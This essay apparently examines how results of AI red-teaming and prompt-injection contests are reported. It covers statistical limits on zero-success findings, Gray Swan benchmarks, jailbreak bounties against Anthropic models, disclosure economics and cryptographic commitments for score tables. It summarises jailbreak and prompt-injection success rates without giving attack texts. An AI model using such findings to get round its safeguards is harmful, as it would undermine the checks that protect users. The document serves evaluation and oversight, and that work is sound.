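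The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an internal test in which Reflection added a short instruction telling Beam to ignore commands hidden in the material it reads. No attack succeeded in 560 episodes. Reflection notes that the reported 0.00 per cent means it observed no successes, not that the failure rate is zero. The statistical upper limit is about 0.5 per cent, and it applies to only one kind of attack because every episode used the same template for the hidden message.

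Attempts in a real contest are not independent. People try variations on an idea that has already failed, and some tasks are much easier than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark that show how much this matters:

| Attempts | Reported chance of at least one success | Chance if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
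| 1 | 4.7 per cent | 4.7 per cent |
| 10 | 33.6 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 100 | 63 per cent | 99 per cent |

Participants probably break the easy scenarios early, so most later attempts target scenarios where attacks nearly always fail. Each further failure therefore adds less information than the one before. If 30,000 failed attempts came from 100 people who each kept trying versions of one idea, it would be safer to count 100 trials than 30,000. That would give an upper limit of 3 per cent on the chance that another person with similar skills would succeed.

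Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes how Anthropic and Gray Swan paid people to look for ways past the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking. By 5 June 2026, entrants in the public part had made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. In a private part, none of 2,000 submissions succeeded.

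The formula gives upper limits of 0.003 per cent for universal jailbreaks in the public part and 0.15 per cent for any jailbreak in the private one. Both are too optimistic because the formula counts every attempt equally, however long it took. Anthropic thinks the 100,000 attempts took on the order of 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each. But Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, had a jailbreak that used the protected model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, and needed five days to adapt it to the final safeguards.

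The public entrants also attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledges this and lists other limits. Entrants couldn't automate their attacks heavily or rewind a conversation after a block, and the private part was short and open only to verified people. The private part was also so difficult that Anthropic switched to paying participants by the hour, partly to keep them engaged. When nobody wins a contest, some of the silence may come from people who have given up.

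The UK AI Security Institute got further, finding a jailbreak within hours that got answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not yet to complete long tasks reliably. This doesn't contradict the bounty's result, because the bounty counted only completed tasks. But a reader who saw only "100,000 attempts, no universal jailbreak" would have been badly prepared for the next few days, when a bypass found by Amazon researchers led the US government to impose export controls.

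### Ranks without scores

If five target systems are equally hard to break, and each faces 1,000 independent attempts with a 3 per cent chance of success, each should fail about 30 times, with a standard deviation of 5.4. The best and worst of the five will typically end up 12 or 13 failures apart, at perhaps 24 and 36. If the organiser publishes only the order, readers will see a best and a worst system even though the five are equally hard to break. They would see the same thing if the true rates ran from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent.

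A second contest can help outsiders judge whether a ranking reflects real differences between systems. Five equally good systems can finish in 120 different orders, so a new, independent contest would have less than a 1 per cent chance of repeating the first order. If the order did repeat, the differences would almost certainly be real, unless both contests shared a flaw such as a biased judge. Readers still wouldn't know how large the differences were.

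Anthropic's system card claims in its opening summary that Mythos 5 got the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark built from contest attacks, and gives the scores in its detailed section. An attacker given 100 attempts succeeds 4.8 per cent of the time against Mythos 5, 6.1 per cent against its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and 9.6 per cent against Opus 4.8. The benchmark has 19 scenarios. If they count equally, each is worth up to 5.3 percentage points, so a change in a single scenario could account for the lead over Mythos Preview. With one attempt, the attacker's success rate is 0.1 per cent against all three models.

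### One average for several systems

Suppose an organiser reports that attacks on eight anonymised systems succeeded 5 per cent of the time overall, and that each system faced the same number of attempts. The eight success rates must then add up to 40 percentage points. Every system could have failed 5 per cent of the time, or one could have failed 40 per cent of the time and the other seven never. An outsider can infer only that the rate for any particular system was between 0 and 40 per cent.

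The average is more informative about the group. At most four of the eight systems can have a rate of 10 per cent or more, and at most two can have a rate of 20 per cent or more, because otherwise the eight rates would add up to more than 40 percentage points. These limits hold only if every system received the same number of attempts. A system that received a twentieth of the attempts could have failed every time without pushing the average above 5 per cent.

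Real systems usually differ less than an overall average allows. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the overall rate across 13 models was 3.2 per cent. With equal traffic, one model could have had a rate as high as 42 per cent, but the highest was 8.5 per cent. This is somewhat reassuring for a reader who has only an average, but the DEF CON challenge mixed bare research models with filtered products, and rates in such a mixture could easily vary much more.

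Averages over tasks hide differences in the same way. In the same contest, attacks worked 4.8 per cent of the time on agents that used software tools, 3.1 per cent on agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5 per cent on coding agents. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't follow this pattern, as attacks worked more often when it operated a screen (1.1 per cent) than when it used tools (0.6 per cent). Successful attacks on it were also concentrated in 13 of 37 scenarios, whereas entrants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in each of the 37. A company considering Opus for a particular job would need to know whether the job resembled one of the 13.

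Outsiders can sometimes narrow the range of possible scores by combining a published average with the scores that individual companies disclose. If eight companies' systems average 5 per cent and one company announces a score of 1 per cent, the other seven must average nearly 5.6. If six companies announce scores of 1 per cent, the remaining two must average 17, so readers can infer that at least one of them did badly, though neither disclosed its score.

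### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have a stronger version of this argument, known as unravelling, that doesn't require a published average. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set it out in 1981, and *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) calls the result a canonical prediction about disclosure.

Suppose five companies' models scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 in a safety contest, where higher is safer. Each company knows its own score and can either publish it or stay silent. It can't lie, because the organiser would confirm the real figure. Buyers know the five scores but not which company got which. They pay more for a model they believe is safer, and they assume that a silent company has the average score of all the silent companies.

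| Scores of the silent companies | What buyers assume about each | Who gains most by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | The company with 90 |
| 70, 50, 30, 10 | 40 | The company with 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | The company with 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | The company with 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

The company with 90 publishes because buyers would otherwise assume its model scored 50. Once it publishes, the average score of the silent companies drops, so the company with 70 has more to gain by publishing too. This continues, without any law requiring it, until only the worst company is silent and buyers can tell that it has the lowest score.

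At least one of this argument's assumptions must be false for Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest. If they all held, every company except the worst would identify itself, making it pointless to withhold company names. Yet seven models from the contest are still on the leaderboard under code names, with middling scores.

### When silence means less

One assumption behind the unravelling argument is that publishing costs nothing. According to *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) showed how costs can stop the unravelling.

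Suppose publishing a score harms a company as much as losing 15 points would, perhaps because it reveals an unreleased product or draws attackers' attention. The companies with 90, 70 and 50 still publish. Publishing would raise buyers' estimate of the company with 30 by only 10 points, from the silent average of 20, so it stays silent, as does the company with 10. Buyers can still infer that a silent company scored low, but they can no longer tell whether it scored 30 or 10.

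Buyers may not know how much publishing would cost a particular company. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models this case and finds that full disclosure and partial disclosure can both be stable in the ordinary sense. Where both are possible, full disclosure fails a stricter test because some silent companies could explain their silence in a way that buyers would have reason to believe. Such an explanation is credible because, for example, a company could have both an excellent score and an unusually good reason for secrecy.

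Buyers may also be unsure whether a result exists. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) began the study of this problem. In the five-company example, suppose each company has a 50 per cent chance of being tested, and buyers can't tell which ones were. The tested companies with scores of 30 and 10 can then stay silent and be mistaken for untested ones. Buyers' best estimate for any silent company is about 41, even if its model scored 10. If buyers believed that 90 per cent of companies had been tested, only a company with a score of 10 would stay silent, and the estimate would fall to about 24.

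A company can hide bad results more easily when outsiders don't know how many results it has. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) uses the example of hedge funds, which may trade for a while before they show anyone their returns. Investors don't know how long that period was, so a fund with a bad start can leave out the early months and look like a younger fund. Gray Swan has held its prompt-injection contest repeatedly since late 2025. A company whose model did badly in the first few rounds could cite only the later ones, and readers who didn't know when it first entered wouldn't notice the omission.

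The argument also assumes that buyers respond to every small change in what they believe. *Withholding Verifiable Information* studies buyers who can't respond so finely. Suppose a hospital approves any model whose expected score is at least 45. If all five companies stay silent, the hospital expects each model to score 50 and approves all five. The company whose model scored 90 gains nothing by publishing, so the unravelling never starts. It would start if the hospital wanted only the safest model.

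Outsiders can't infer anything about scores from silence if the companies agreed to it before anyone had a score, as the companies at DEF CON did. The estimate for each of the five then stays at 50. Outsiders might still learn something from the agreement if a company that privately expected to do badly had insisted on it. And if the agreement bound only the organiser, companies with good scores could identify themselves afterwards, which would start the unravelling late. Gray Swan hasn't said when the labs asked for its seven code names, so readers shouldn't treat the names as an admission of poor scores.

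### Do readers notice what is missing?

Unravelling depends on sceptical readers, and experiments suggest that many people aren't sceptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player held private information and chose whether to disclose it to another, who then acted. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the receiver to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers interpreted silence too generously unless they got repeated feedback.

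The effect on the five companies could be large. Suppose half the buyers assume that any silent company has an average score of 50, and the other half reason correctly. The company that scored 30 does better by staying silent, because buyers then value its model at 35 on average (half of them at 50 and half at 20). The company that scored 10 also stays silent. The first group of buyers overestimates these two models by an average of 30 points, while the second group is right on average.

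The need for feedback is a particular problem for AI safety. A player in a laboratory game can learn after each round what the other player was hiding, but a bank that chooses a model once a year may never find out that its supplier had a bad contest score. However, the bank has more at stake and can hire people who know which contests took place. A VoxEU summary of research on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

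A company with a bad score is protected when readers don't ask why the score is missing. Misreading published scores is a different problem, and it doesn't always lead to less disclosure. In the model in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), the audience takes in published information imperfectly, and the more noise there is, the higher the disclosure cost at which full disclosure is still possible.

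### Contest results in companies' own reports

AI companies choose which contest results to include in the reports they publish with their models. If a company enters the same model in ten comparable contests and cites only its best result, luck alone will put that result about 1.5 standard deviations above the model's usual performance. Private testing on Chatbot Arena similarly let companies choose which variant's result to publish.

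A company can also be selective within a single test. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts to hijack the model succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, an attacker with 200 attempts got through 78.6 per cent of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. A press release could truthfully quote either 0 per cent or 78.6 per cent. Anthropic published both figures, but in a 212-page document that most customers won't read.

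The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also includes results that a company trying only to look good would have left out. In tests with a web browser, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time without safeguards, compared with 5.9 per cent for Mythos Preview. The safeguards in use at the time reduced the rate for Mythos 5 to 6.5 per cent. An updated set reduced it to zero in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, but Anthropic had not yet deployed that set, so quoting only the zero would have overstated the protection customers had.

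Anthropic did drop one contest-based result. Earlier cards included a score from the same Gray Swan benchmark for direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the section is about third parties who hijack an agent, so the direct score no longer belongs there. This is plausible because direct attacks succeeded much less often than indirect ones in the contest that supplied the original attacks, so omitting the direct score would not obviously make a model look safer. Readers could notice the omission only because Anthropic had published the score before.

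Summaries deserve more caution than the detailed sections behind them. In its summary for Fable 5.1, a later model, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak. Readers can't interpret that without knowing how many people looked, for how long, and what counts as critical. A summary can also mislead by giving only half of a result. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, attempts in Gray Swan's automated tests of Beam rarely succeeded, but outside biology and chemistry a persistent search could succeed in most scenarios.

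How much should readers infer when a company's report doesn't mention a contest? It depends on how often companies with good results cite them. Suppose 100 models took part in contests, and half did well:

| Companies that cite their results | Silent after a good result | Silent after a bad result | Share of silent models that did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent of good results, 30 per cent of bad ones | 10 | 35 | 78 per cent |
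| 20 per cent of good results, 10 per cent of bad ones | 40 | 45 | 53 per cent |

Silence is a serious warning in the first case but provides almost no information in the second, where most companies don't mention contests whatever the outcome. Nobody appears to have measured these shares for AI companies, so a missing contest result is weak evidence for now. The evidence is stronger when the company has cited the same contest before, or when it boasts about one contest and omits another that its model is known to have entered.

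What an outsider can infer from silence also depends on who withheld the results. A company's omission may reflect its own score, but the government's failure to publish the Arlington report is no evidence that any particular one of the four companies did badly, since no account says the companies made that decision.

Reflection has made its own future silence easier to interpret, because readers already know that Beam was a target in Gray Swan's IPI Black contest. If other companies in the contest publish good scores and Reflection publishes nothing, buyers will have reason to suspect that Beam did badly.

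## Can a competition be checked without publishing everything?

An organiser can keep attack texts or company names private and still give outsiders something firmer than its word. It can combine several of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | What stays hidden | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules set before the event | Whether the organiser kept its promise | Whatever the rules exempt | Some companies may not take part |
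| A delay with an end date | Whether publication happened on time | Everything until that date | Buyers have to wait |
| A table of totals | Turnout, success rates and whether the sums add up | Individual attacks and verdicts | A few hours of staff time |
| Release of retired test items | Whether the questions were fair | Items still in use | New questions for the next event |
| Access for vetted researchers | The researchers' published analysis | The raw data | Legal agreements and staff support |
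| An independent auditor with all the data | The auditor's conclusions | The raw data | The auditor's fees |

### Promises and dates

In May 2024, a few months before the ARIA pilot, NIST (2024) said that it decides before each evaluation how much to make public. Companies could choose anonymity, but the public would still get "the specific results of all technologies" it evaluated. Yet the appendix to the pilot report gives scores for three of the seven applications, and the Arlington report never came out. Outsiders can use such a promise to notice when something is missing, although it can't force an organiser to publish.

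NIST (2026) made a more specific promise in July 2026, when it launched a programme that tests AI models on data it keeps private. It says it will publish each eligible model's name, scores and measures of uncertainty, so a company knows before it submits a model that the results will appear under the model's name. The programme's overview doesn't define "eligible", which leaves NIST some discretion over which results to publish. The programme started with results from a single model, so it is too early to tell whether the rule discourages companies from submitting models.

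A delay is easy to check if it has an end date. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten research problems for testing AI systems. They posted the answers online in encrypted form and promised to release them on 13 February. According to the United Nations University, they planned to publish the decryption key that day. Anyone who had saved the encrypted file could then open the original answers.

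The US defence research agency DARPA set dates for releasing some material from its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest in which AI systems found and repaired software flaws without human help. In August 2025, DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* listed four finalists' systems as already public, a fifth as due on 10 August and more as due on 24 August. But Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reported in *SoK*, a study of the contest, that the contest's data were still awaiting DARPA's official release.

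### Totals and retired questions

An organiser can publish totals with little effort, but has to choose the right ones. In Zindi's closing announcement for the African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge, meganomaly reports that entrants submitted 42,329 attacks and that 4,216 reached the final dataset. The announcement also names the AI judges and gives the weights in the final score: 55 per cent for quality, 20 for diversity, 15 for reproducibility and 10 for effort.

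About 38,000 of the 42,329 attacks were removed because they were malformed, repeated other attacks or didn't work reliably. The only figure for any of these groups is "thousands" of duplicates. The remaining 4,216 attacks are 10 per cent of the total, but that isn't a success rate, because it counts a copy of a working attack the same as a failure. A count of the attacks left after each stage would have let readers separate the duplicates from the failures.

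Totals can also expose a discrepancy. After the AIxCC final, CyberScoop reported that the finalists had found 77 per cent of the flaws planted by the organisers and patched 61 per cent. MeriTalk reported 54 found and 43 patched. Together, these figures imply 70 planted flaws, but Zhang and colleagues count 63. The organisers left five software projects out of the scoring, which might account for the other seven flaws, though this is a guess.

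Publishing old test questions lets outsiders judge whether the test was fair, but the organiser then has to write new ones. Abouzaid and colleagues, who can't reuse their ten problems, say a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable ones a year. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends keeping a large share of test items private, because developers can train their models even on imitations of the released ones. An organiser could retire and publish a few questions after each event and keep the rest private.

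### Sealing the score table

An organiser that isn't ready to publish its scores can use a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, to prove later that it hasn't changed them. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives the two properties a commitment needs: hiding, which means nobody can read the contents early, and binding, which means the organiser can't swap them.

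The usual tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single digit produces a completely different one. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the formula

c = Hash(m‖r)

where m is the message, r is a random string, and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. In the imaginary contest with five target systems named after birds, the organiser would proceed like this:

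1. Save the final score table as a file, including the line "Heron, 2.0 per cent".
2. Generate a long random string and add it to the end of the file.
3. Run the file through a standard hash function.
4. Publish the resulting hash on a fixed date, somewhere the organiser can't edit it later.
5. When the embargo ends, publish the table and the random string.

Anyone can then repeat the third step and compare the result with the published hash. If the organiser has changed Heron's 2.0 to 1.0, the hashes won't match. To hide the change, the organiser would need a different file with the same hash, and no known method can find one for a modern hash function.

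The long random string stops people from guessing the table, because it makes the number of possible files far too large to search. Without it, outsiders who knew the file's format and that each of the five rates was between 0 and 10 per cent, to one decimal place, would have only 101⁵ possible tables to try, or about 10.5 billion. A computer that tried a billion a second would find the right one within 11 seconds.

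Anthropic has used commitments for unpatched software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe some flaws without naming the software and admit that this makes their claims hard to verify. They therefore published hashes of the withheld documents and promised to reveal each one within 135 days of reporting the flaw. None of the safety contests described so far appears to have published a hash of its score table, although doing so would take almost no effort.

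A commitment proves only that the table hasn't changed since the organiser sealed it. The hash will still match if the judge made mistakes or the organiser altered the scores before sealing them. Sealing each day's log during the contest would make later tampering harder. Before the first attack, the organiser could also seal the list that matches code names to models, which would stop it from swapping two names after seeing the scores.

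The organiser may also never publish the score table, and readers can't recover the scores from the hash alone. Or it could publish hashes of several versions of the table and later reveal only the most convenient version. To prevent that, it should announce in advance where and when it will publish a single hash for the event.

Using one hash for the whole table also forces the organiser to reveal every score or none. If it hashes each row separately with a different random string, it can give Heron's maker the string for Heron's row. The company can then prove Heron's score to a hospital or a bank without revealing anyone else's.

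Buyers might also want to know whether the product on sale is the model that entrants attacked. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how a company can commit to a private model and then prove that its answers come from that model. In that workflow, the company sees the audit questions before it commits, so it could prepare a model specially for them. In a contest, the company should commit before the first attack.

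A more elaborate method, verifiable computation, could prove that Heron's 2 per cent follows from a sealed log without revealing the log, though it would not show that the verdicts in the log were right. According to *IMMACULATE*, special hardware can do this at nearly normal speed if people trust the hardware, while mathematical proofs give a stronger guarantee but require much more computation.

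### What the AIxCC data explained

Checking verdicts or explaining a result requires the data themselves. In the AIxCC final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours on real software containing planted flaws. They earned points for demonstrating flaws, patching them and linking related findings, and lost points for inaccurate submissions. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, followed by Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7.

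A reader might conclude from those three numbers that the winning system was nearly 80 per cent better than its closest rival. The score breakdown shows that accuracy decided second place. Before penalties for inaccurate submissions, Theori led Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0, but it then lost 16.3 points while Trail of Bits lost 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues needed more than the score table to explain the winner's lead. The organisers gave them the full competition database, including logs and records of what each system did during the final. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their scores levelled off partway through, while Team Atlanta kept scoring in all seven phases. The researchers conclude that system stability explains most of the gap.

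The researchers couldn't determine why the systems had failed, because teams had chosen which operating records to upload. Their best guess is that Trail of Bits and Theori both had trouble with Wireshark, a program whose compiled test files took up about a terabyte of disk space. They say they therefore can't tell whether a low score came from weak technology, a crash or a bad strategy. They recommend that future organisers design their logs for later analysis as well as for live scoring.

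The researchers also tried some basic tools on the 63 planted flaws. Fuzzing, which feeds a program altered inputs until something breaks, found 34 of them, and two AI patching tools correctly fixed 31 and 33. Zhang and colleagues infer that a system that did only these basic things, but did them reliably, would have finished in the top three.

The study relied on privileged access and was not an independent audit. Members of Team Atlanta, two other finalist teams and Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest for DARPA, co-wrote the study, and a gift from Team Atlanta partly funded it. The researchers offered all seven teams drafts to review, and published enough detail for readers to see that Team Atlanta's system also failed silently on one group of challenges. But other researchers can't fully check the analysis without the same data.

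### What an auditor could add

An independent auditor would see everything and publish only conclusions. Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. One reason is that auditors have limited access. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, they can typically use only a model's public interface. A competition is easier to audit in this respect, because the organiser has the log and can share it without asking a company for more access to its model.

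The auditor could recount the totals, confirm that the organiser had applied its disclosure rules to every company equally, and recheck a sample of verdicts. If it checked 300 accepted attacks chosen at random and found no mistakes, the share of all accepted attacks that were wrongly accepted would probably be below 1 per cent. At five minutes per attack, the check would take 25 hours.

Harder tasks take longer to check. The two AI patching tools in the AIxCC study produced 110 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts found that 46 of them were wrong. Reviewing the patches took about two weeks of one person's time. Automatic checks alone would have overstated the number of correct patches by more than 70 per cent, which is a strong argument for having people check at least a sample.

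Someone has to pay for independent audits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic money as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. The companies would still be paying to audit contests in which their own models compete, but no single company would choose its auditor.

An auditor also needs to protect the organiser's secrets. *Position* (2025) argues that outside evaluation has to protect the evaluator's private information as well as the company's, and that current methods do this badly. For example, an auditor that also worked for one of the tested companies could pass on test questions that the organiser planned to reuse.

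### Reporting standards and legal duties

In 2025 and 2026, several groups published guidance on reporting AI evaluations, but little of it fits a public red teaming contest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for describing chemical and biological tests in model reports. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft voluntary guidance on automated tests and says consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises third-party evaluators on behalf of ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. It explicitly excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results.

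In its broader guidance, ISED asks all evaluators to state a test's purpose and method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. ISED accepts that evaluators should share dangerous details only with developers or trusted institutions, but its default is to "maximize transparency".

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) comes closest to what a contest needs, though it is only a voluntary reporting format. It asks evaluators to report who received the results and when, what restrictions limited publication, and how they dealt with the risk that bad results would go unpublished. It also asks about cryptographic commitments.

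The closest thing to a legal duty is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The International Network notes that the code requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results are valid, both within the test and outside it. The code is voluntary and covers companies, not contest organisers. It could still matter indirectly, because without the totals and judging rules, a company that relied on a contest score as evidence of safety would struggle to show that the score was valid.

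Public records laws may cover contests that governments run. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for a document such as the Arlington report, though the agency can withhold trade secrets and some internal drafts. The Act doesn't apply to a private organiser such as Gray Swan, and no transparency law appears to require private organisers to publish contest results.

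### A one-page minimum report

Until a standard exists, organisers could publish one page after every event. For the imaginary contest, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entrants by stage | 900 signed up, 300 made an attempt, 180 submitted an attack |
| Attempts | 40,000 attempts, 10,000 submissions, 1,000 successes; exact copies removed first |
| Judging | One AI judge; staff rechecked 300 accepted attacks and rejected 12 |
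| Sponsors' rights over publication | Companies that lent systems could ask for code names before the event; none could block the totals |
| Withheld: two company names | Products not yet on sale; until release or 1 June, whichever comes first |
| Withheld: attack texts | They may still work; no end date, review every year |

Readers can calculate from the page that 2.5 per cent of attempts and 10 per cent of submissions succeeded. The recheck suggests that about 4 per cent of the successes were mistakes. The row on sponsors' rights shows whether a company could have seen its score before asking for anonymity.

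Publishing most of this would take little extra work, because the organiser needs the counts anyway to award prizes and answer to its sponsors. Zindi published about half of these items in a forum post for a contest with $5,000 in prizes. Rechecking verdicts takes the most work, but a small organiser that doesn't do it could write "no recheck", which is useful to know.

A more serious concern is that companies might not take part. The page doesn't require company names, so the companies that attended DEF CON in 2023 could have accepted most of it. A company might still object to an end date for its anonymity, or to readers learning that it had a veto. The organiser could write "no end date" and describe the veto without saying who asked for it. If a company refuses even those terms, the organiser has to decide whether including that company's model justifies making the contest less credible.

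Requiring teams to accept disclosure may not deter them from entering. The AIxCC rules allowed teams' source code and performance data to be published, and 42 teams still entered. But the top three prizes totaled $8.5 million, so contests with smaller prizes may be less able to set such terms.

The page carries little risk of misuse because it contains no attack texts. Describing the judging method takes some care, since detailed marking rules for a question about biological weapons could reveal what a correct answer contains. The organiser could describe those rules in general terms and show the full version to a government institute. If even the number of successes seemed dangerous, the organiser could publish a hash of that number and give a date for revealing it.

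An organiser could still fill in the report dishonestly or not publish it. Sponsors are best placed to prevent this because they can make the report a condition of funding and hold back the last payment until it appears.
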